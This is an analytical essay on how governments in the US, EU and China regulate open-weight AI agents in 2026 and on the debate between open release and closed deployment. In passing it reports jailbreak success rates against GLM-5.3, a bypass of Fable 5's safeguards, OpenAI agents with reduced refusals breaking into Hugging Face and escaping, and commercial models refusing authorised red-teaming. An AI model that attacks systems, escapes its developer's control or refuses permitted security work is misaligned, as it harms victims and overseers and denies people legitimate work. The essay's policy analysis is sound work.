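Officials presented the detailed framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and have not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework also explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) described the arrangement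 as effectively a licensing system.

Makers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some fear customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. She notes that the exclusion also exempts the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A voluntary process was unlikely to reach those models anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says it was never "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

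The government has acted much more forcefully against closed models. On 12 June, according to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

That kind of order works only if a company can turn the model off. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology that are already published, so anyone may send published weights abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The government's strongest legal tool therefore applies mainly to models that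 their developers still control.

The government can also decide what its own staff use. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the order and promoted the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would extend the ban to every AI model from a foreign adversary.

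### State laws

States such as New York and California had passed laws on frontier models by June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's main law has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about a new model by the time they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

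These laws make no exception for open weights, but they do not forbid releasing them. The model in the EU example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be subject to Europe's rules on systemic risk but fall below California's threshold. A state may have trouble collecting a fine from a developer in Beijing with no American assets.

Congress could override the states. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. Enterprise DNA reports that such a bill, the Great American AI Act, has since stalled in the House over the blocking of state laws. According to Nolan, another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian agency instead of the national security agencies.

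### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that the models were already widely used because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of this use was hard to track.

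The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and the government later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. However, a company can also run a Chinese model on its own servers, where the developer cannot access it, which weakens the comparison. The committees respond that a model may still behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

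Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the report's twelve recommendations. Under these recommendations, which are not law, the government would support an American open-weight programme, set a standard for where models come from, and evaluate Chinese models systematically. Companies would have an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. Chinese models could not be used in federal contract work or in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

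The committees also cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, open-weight models have already contributed to serious crime, although this case does not involve GLM-5.3. The case also shows the limits of the recommendations, because a bill of materials lists what a bank's own software contains but would not have stopped an attacker from downloading DeepSeek.

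The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as an attempt to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

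A disclosure rule would have to define what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, has "substantially retrained" a Qwen model and runs it on its own systems. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a Cursor customer might not know that it was using Chinese AI. Most models on Hugging Face do not name a base model, so some companies could not comply accurately.

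### China's support for openness and for control

China's government supports open models but also insists on control, and Webster argues that it has not decided how to balance the two. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers took the phrase about openness as a commitment to open weights, though it goes back to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

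China's main regulation in this area, the Interim Measures of 2023, requires equal emphasis on development and security. Özcan and colleagues note that it covers both open and closed models but deals mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that hosts Kimi K3 for Chinese users therefore has to control the model's output, but uploading the weights to an American website does not by itself count as offering such a service.

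Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The releases have also benefited China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to start-ups, and undercutting American companies' prices.

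He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because anyone using an open model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems could well change officials' minds. When he wrote in August, American and British tests still showed Chinese models well behind the frontier in hacking ability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since narrowed that gap, and Beijing allowed both releases. Either officials still consider the risk acceptable or they have not yet recognised that it has grown.

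The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China had no general AI law in early December 2026, though its government plans further AI legislation. Drafts that Chinese legal scholars published in 2024 would have reduced the liability of people who release AI components as free open source. Those drafts have no official force, and they predate agents that can break into a company network.

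### Law in force and proposals

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force | Lighter duties for open-source models without systemic risk, full duties for the rest |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Voluntary review, no licence needed to publish |
| White House framework | Unpublished and voluntary | Reportedly leaves open models out |
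| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force | Bars use by federal civilian agencies |
| California's frontier model law | In force | Transparency and incident reports above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, due in January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's law |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Cover public services in mainland China |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Would bar adversaries' models from federal systems |
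| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would give a civilian agency oversight of frontier models |
| House committees' twelve proposals | Recommendations | Would include limits on contractors and critical infrastructure |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Would affect companies that use them |
| Chinese AI legislation | Planned | Not yet known |

No measure in force prohibits developers from publishing a model's weights on the basis of its capabilities. The European Commission could try to keep a model with systemic risk off the EU market, but it would have to act through the developer.

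### What a ban could reach

According to the dri.es essay, a government should be allowed to block a release only if it is clear that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already make it, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or website. The second condition is harder for a national ban to meet. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) also asks whether such a ban is feasible and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

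A ban would be easiest to enforce against business users, because they have offices, auditors and contracts to lose. Most would stop using a banned model once they found it in their products. This could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, which is the House committees' main concern. It would also raise costs. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. But a ban on business use would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals who hack hospitals would ignore it.

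The United States could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete a model and require American hosts to stop serving it. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Many hosts would probably have dropped the models rather than take on an open-ended risk. Such rules would make a model much less convenient for people who rent access to it, but they would not remove copies from private disks or from ModelScope, Alibaba's download site. Earlier removals suggest that new copies would soon appear elsewhere.

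The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List, according to Axios. This might achieve little, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, and anyone in the United States can still download its GLM-5.3 model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised sanctions as a response to the alleged copying of American models. These could have more effect on companies that pay a Chinese developer. Moonshot's revenue-sharing deals would be exposed to sanctions, but people who download a model under the MIT License pay the developer nothing.

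Cloud companies control the machines that most people would need to run the largest models. A government could make these companies check their customers' identities, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign customers of American clouds. Identity checks would deter some criminals and help investigators trace others. Misuse is much harder to recognise, because a rented server running an attack looks a lot like one running a coding assistant, and the customer may encrypt the traffic.

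The amount of computing does not give an attacker away either. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. A simulated network attack of 100 million tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore needs about

2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about a five-millionth of the threshold in California's law. A rule that makes cloud companies report enormous training runs would miss it completely. The attacker could also rent from a cloud in a country without such rules.

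Restricting chip sales can slow a country's next frontier model, because training one takes many thousands of advanced chips for months. The United States has limited exports of such chips to China since 2022, though smugglers have got some through. But running a copy of an existing model takes only a few chips, and millions of suitable ones are in use around the world. Chip controls may also encourage open releases. Webster points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve all their users while also training new models, and publishing the weights lets others supply the machines. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

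Governments can control a model most effectively before release, when only the developer has the weights. They could require developers to get a licence or, as Anthropic supports, to test their models, and could block release if the results were bad enough. Enforcement would be fairly easy because only a few companies can train models this capable, and the authorities know who they are.

In the United States, a rule restricting the publication of model weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The government tried to control the export of encryption software during the 1990s, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since nobody writes them by hand and people cannot read them. The encryption dispute also showed how little a government can do after publication.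 Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Convicting him could not have recalled them, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges.

A country can license only the developers within its jurisdiction. If the United States had banned open releases of capable agents in 2026, it would have stopped Inkling and Beam 1.0, but the strongest open-weight models came from China and would have appeared anyway. Like a voluntary delay, a ban only postpones access until a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equally capable model. At present, such a model would often already be available.

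China's government could achieve much more on its own, because it has authority over the developers of nearly all the leading open-weight agents. If it stopped further releases, the best new models anyone could download would come from companies such as Reflection and Mistral, and the public frontier might fall back by some months. A joint rule with the United States and Europe would cover almost every important developer, but even that rule would apply only to future models. Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on disks in many countries, and people could keep improving the model.

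## The arguments for open release and for closed deployment

The public argument over open weights intensified in the last week of July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories.

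The companies argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say competition then lowers prices, and customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The companies accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because these create "single points of failure" and can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

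Many of the signatories stand to gain if open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines, Fireworks AI and Together AI host the models, and companies such as DoorDash save money by using them.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He said a ban on business use would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

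Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether those models have open weights. He also fears cyber and biological attacks, which he thinks open weights may make more likely. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and action against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

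Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its revenue. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It also sells mainly hosted access, though it published gpt-oss in 2025. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recounts that OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, once coverage had turned to their absence. Three weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his warning about open models with strong hacking skills. In *The Defender’s Window*, he urges organisations to have agents find and repair their flaws before attackers find them, but he does not ask anyone to restrict open models. He thinks AI may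 end up favouring defenders.

OpenAI can consistently oppose a general ban and still worry about a particular model. Its practice is harder to reconcile with the letter, whose signatories say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI offers its models' strongest hacking abilities only to defenders it trusts. In its cybersecurity plan, it rejects both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to a few selected organisations.

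In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that open models had changed little. He revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of serious software flaws came to light that month. He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for the expensive and turbulent period he expects. He is not a neutral observer either, since his newsletter signed the letter.

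### The case for openness

The argument from the danger of concentrated power has three premises:

1. It is dangerous for a few companies or governments to control the most capable agents.
2. Publishing weights spreads that control.
3. The benefit of spreading it outweighs the harm that the published agents make possible.

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that concentrated control is dangerous, but they disagree about whose control to fear. The signatories worry about control by a handful of providers. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its army and secret police.

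Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, worries that governments can pressure providers. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with an agent's help. If she uses hosted access, the provider can read her plans, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may not be able to sign up, because providers generally want a card from a bank they trust. Gladstein says activists he has worked with have used agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down.

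People can fear concentrated power without supporting open release. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the urgent danger is leading closed labs using AI to build ever stronger AI, and that open-weight models are too weak for this. Its author, who works for a company that hosts open models, wants governments to stop frontier development. Publishing the frontier labs' weights would give more people the means to continue that work.

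### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly people can lose access to a closed model. The Commerce Department's order against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, and the company switched both models off for everyone that night. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Customers could still use Anthropic's weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

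The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

The government's motives were also in doubt. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security.

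The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

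A company in Berlin that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, through no fault of its own and with no say in when access would return. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown, and no American order could have disabled the copies people downloaded.

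The shutdown was short and customers had other models to fall back on, so this one case is weak evidence of how often access will disappear or how much damage that will do. It also supports the case for closed deployment, because Anthropic could have ended the danger within hours if the way round Fable 5's safeguards had been as serious as officials feared. People who see the power to cut off access as a protection and those who see it as a threat agree about how it works but disagree about whether to trust the government and company that control it.

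### How far open weights spread control

Gladstein's dissident gets full privacy only if she can run the agent on her own machine. Gladstein accepts that models that run on a phone are too weak for the personal agents activists need. The blogger jyn estimates that the hardware for running GLM-5.3 Flash at home costs about $5,000 to $15,000. A $10,000 machine that lasts four years costs $208 a month, before electricity. Ten journalists sharing it would each pay about $21 a month, but few activists in poor countries could buy one alone.

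Most people have to rent access to the largest open-weight agents, so their prompts still go to someone else's servers. But they gain some independence, because if one host cuts them off they can move to another, perhaps in a country outside their own government's jurisdiction. Fable 5's users could not switch hosts, because one company could turn the model off everywhere.

Open weights also help governments and companies that are already powerful. A state that spies on its citizens can download the same model as a dissident and run thousands of copies for every one she can afford. Computing power is very unevenly spread, and an estimate cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) puts 75 percent of the world's capacity in the United States. Open release also does not address the danger of the secret military model that Amodei fears.

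Users also depend on a few companies for new models. Someone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep it but cannot make Moonshot publish the next version. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, a Z.ai executive, who said in November 2025 that the company had to be open "right now" for people to use its models. A company that opens its models to win customers may stop once it has them, and Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max private.

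Hedlin notes that some American open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free. American open-weight developers get much of their support from Nvidia, which has also acquired Hugging Face. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned, people in the industry feared for the future of open weights, according to Gladstein.

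Open weights therefore protect access to existing models better than access to future ones. That is valuable to a hospital that wants to use the same model for five years, but much less so to a country that wants a counterweight to the leading AI companies, because an old copy falls further behind with every new closed model.

Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the model. Almost everyone, including Amodei, agrees that it does for a model that sorts complaints or summarises documents. The serious dispute is over agents that can break into networks or might help someone make a biological weapon. Neither the dissident nor the hospital needs those abilities, so concern for users' independence mainly supports publishing useful models that are some way behind the frontier. Concern about concentrated power, however, supports publishing the most capable agents, which could also do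 the most harm.

### The case for closed deployment

The opposing argument can also be set out in premises:

1. Some agents can help people do severe harm.
2. A provider that hosts such an agent can detect and stop much of its misuse.
3. Publishing the weights ends the provider's ability to do so.
4. No safeguard that survives publication yet does the same job.

It follows that developers should keep such agents closed for now. The argument does not apply to harmless models, and it would no longer apply to dangerous ones if researchers found safeguards that last. The companies behind the July letter concede that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. They dispute how valuable that control was and whether keeping it justifies the drawbacks.

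The best evidence that a provider's safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which is itself a provider. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic also said that its own staff, outside groups, and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", one method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

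Even so, somebody found a narrow way around the safeguards within weeks, and Anthropic suspects that no model can yet resist every such attempt. Hosted safeguards can be useful without being perfect, because the provider can block a trick once it learns of it. But they need to catch serious misuse before it causes harm, and providers have published little that would let outsiders judge how often they do so.

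The claim that nothing can replace a provider's safeguards is the one most likely to stop being true. Filtering biology from the training data has worked in small models, but no comparable method exists for hacking. Hedlin treats this as a research problem that the United States is well placed to solve. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they publish models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Closed labs could also sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' output. The money might well produce better open models, but they would not necessarily be safe.

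### When providers fail or refuse

The break-in at Hugging Face complicates the case for closed deployment, because a closed developer's own models carried it out. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for a test, and according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the company took around ten days to identify the problem. Brockman acknowledges that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. A provider's filters and logs are designed mainly to control its customers, so they offer little protection when the provider itself is careless.

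The incident undermines the claim that closed models are safe, but they could still be safer than open ones. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it noticed them, which a developer cannot do once the weights are public. The incident is a good argument for outside supervision of closed labs, but a much weaker argument for releasing the weights of the model that escaped.

Refusals of legitimate work are a more direct drawback. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, says commercial models regularly refuse authorised red teaming, in which security staff attack a client's systems. They may also refuse to reproduce a known attack or analyse a criminal's tools, even when the tester has a contract and written authorisation. The firm says running open-weight models locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work. It also uses them for privileged documents that cannot leave its systems.

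Providers have tried to fix this by vetting defenders. Brockman advises security teams to apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme before an emergency, so they can use a model meant for incident response and malware analysis. Vetting could meet much of the need, and Mishcon de Reya itself favours tiered access with real accountability. But the provider still decides whom to trust, and a government can overrule it. The June order covered Mythos 5, so even a vetted security company in Paris would have lost access.

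A defender who needs independence could keep an open-weight model as a backup and use a stronger closed model when one is available. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 showed that the backup does not have to be one of the best hacking agents.

### "Others will release it anyway"

Developers and commentators often say that holding a model back is pointless because someone else will soon publish an equal one. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were already closing the gap. The releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro in quick succession over the following months mostly supported this claim.

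Still, the prediction is less certain than it sounds, because it depends heavily on China's government. In July, a month after his earlier piece, Uren wrote that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was probably ending. He doubted that the government would be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. Releases since then suggest that his July view was at least premature.

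The argument that open models will be released "anyway" also depends on those releases being independent of what closed labs do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. If distillation matters much, closed labs are helping to produce the open models that supposedly make their restraint pointless, and they could slow those models by guarding their output better. Uren notes that Lambert and Ball, by then at OpenAI, both doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese models' ability. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, and that chip controls would hold them back further.

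Suppose the prediction is right and a rival will almost certainly publish an equal model. Waiting may still be worthwhile. Say a new agent would give attackers one unit of help a month for a year. Publishing it now adds 12 units. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival publishes an equal agent after six months, and otherwise nobody does, waiting leaves an expected

0.9 × 6 = 5.4 units.

Waiting therefore prevents more than half of the harm, even though a rival's release is very likely. It also denies legitimate users more than half of the benefit, so the developer still has to weigh the harm prevented against the benefit lost.

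The argument also cannot justify releasing the best model, because no other developer has an equally good one to publish. The developer of the second-best model has a stronger case, but only for the abilities its model shares with those already public. If several developers each publish because they expect the others to, those expectations help cause the releases they predict.

People who think the spread of hacking ability is inevitable do not all conclude that developers should publish. Saxe wants defenders everywhere to have agents before attackers learn to use them well. Brockman urges companies to hurry while OpenAI keeps its strongest abilities restricted. Mishcon de Reya compares the problem to cryptography, where engineers design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows the algorithm. It thinks closed weights may delay the long-term outcome but will not change it.

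Hedlin concludes instead that America should publish safer models so that China does not supply the whole world. This could improve the models that schools, companies and governments use, but it would not affect criminals, who can choose the least restricted model available. Hedlin argues more convincingly that if both countries published frontier models, a joint safety standard would bind them equally, and Beijing would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry.

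### Letting tests decide

Both sides have moved towards judging a model by its abilities. Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and says the results should show whether openness adds danger. The companies that signed the July letter want rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capability, and Lehane (2026) set this out as a task for Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

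Three proposals before Congress in early December would put versions of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that it would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is weaker than a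 rival bill and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He suspects commercial motives, as did the critics who accused Anthropic in July of wanting overly strict rules.

The main objection to testing is that large companies can afford it more easily. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $20 million would spend 10 percent. Mishcon de Reya describes the fear that such costs would quietly end open development while the large labs continued. OpenAI has faced similar suspicions. When it asked California in August to add to its AI safety law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing harm might be only part of its intention.

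Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but does not want AI labs to set the threshold alone. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not those with models close to the frontier, which are the most likely to challenge the large labs. Governments could pay to test these developers' models, as the British and American institutes in effect did when they assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

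Public money would not remove every disadvantage. Testers can examine a closed model with its provider's filters in place, but they have to assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so two equally capable agents could get different results under the same rule. If the closed agent fails, its developer can add a filter and try again within days, whereas the open agent's developer may have to retrain it or keep the weights private. Supporters of openness could fairly complain that, for the most capable agents, this comes close to a ban on open release. But the different treatment would reflect a real difference in what the developers can do after release.

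A testing rule in one country, like a ban, would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei says testing would need China's participation. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.
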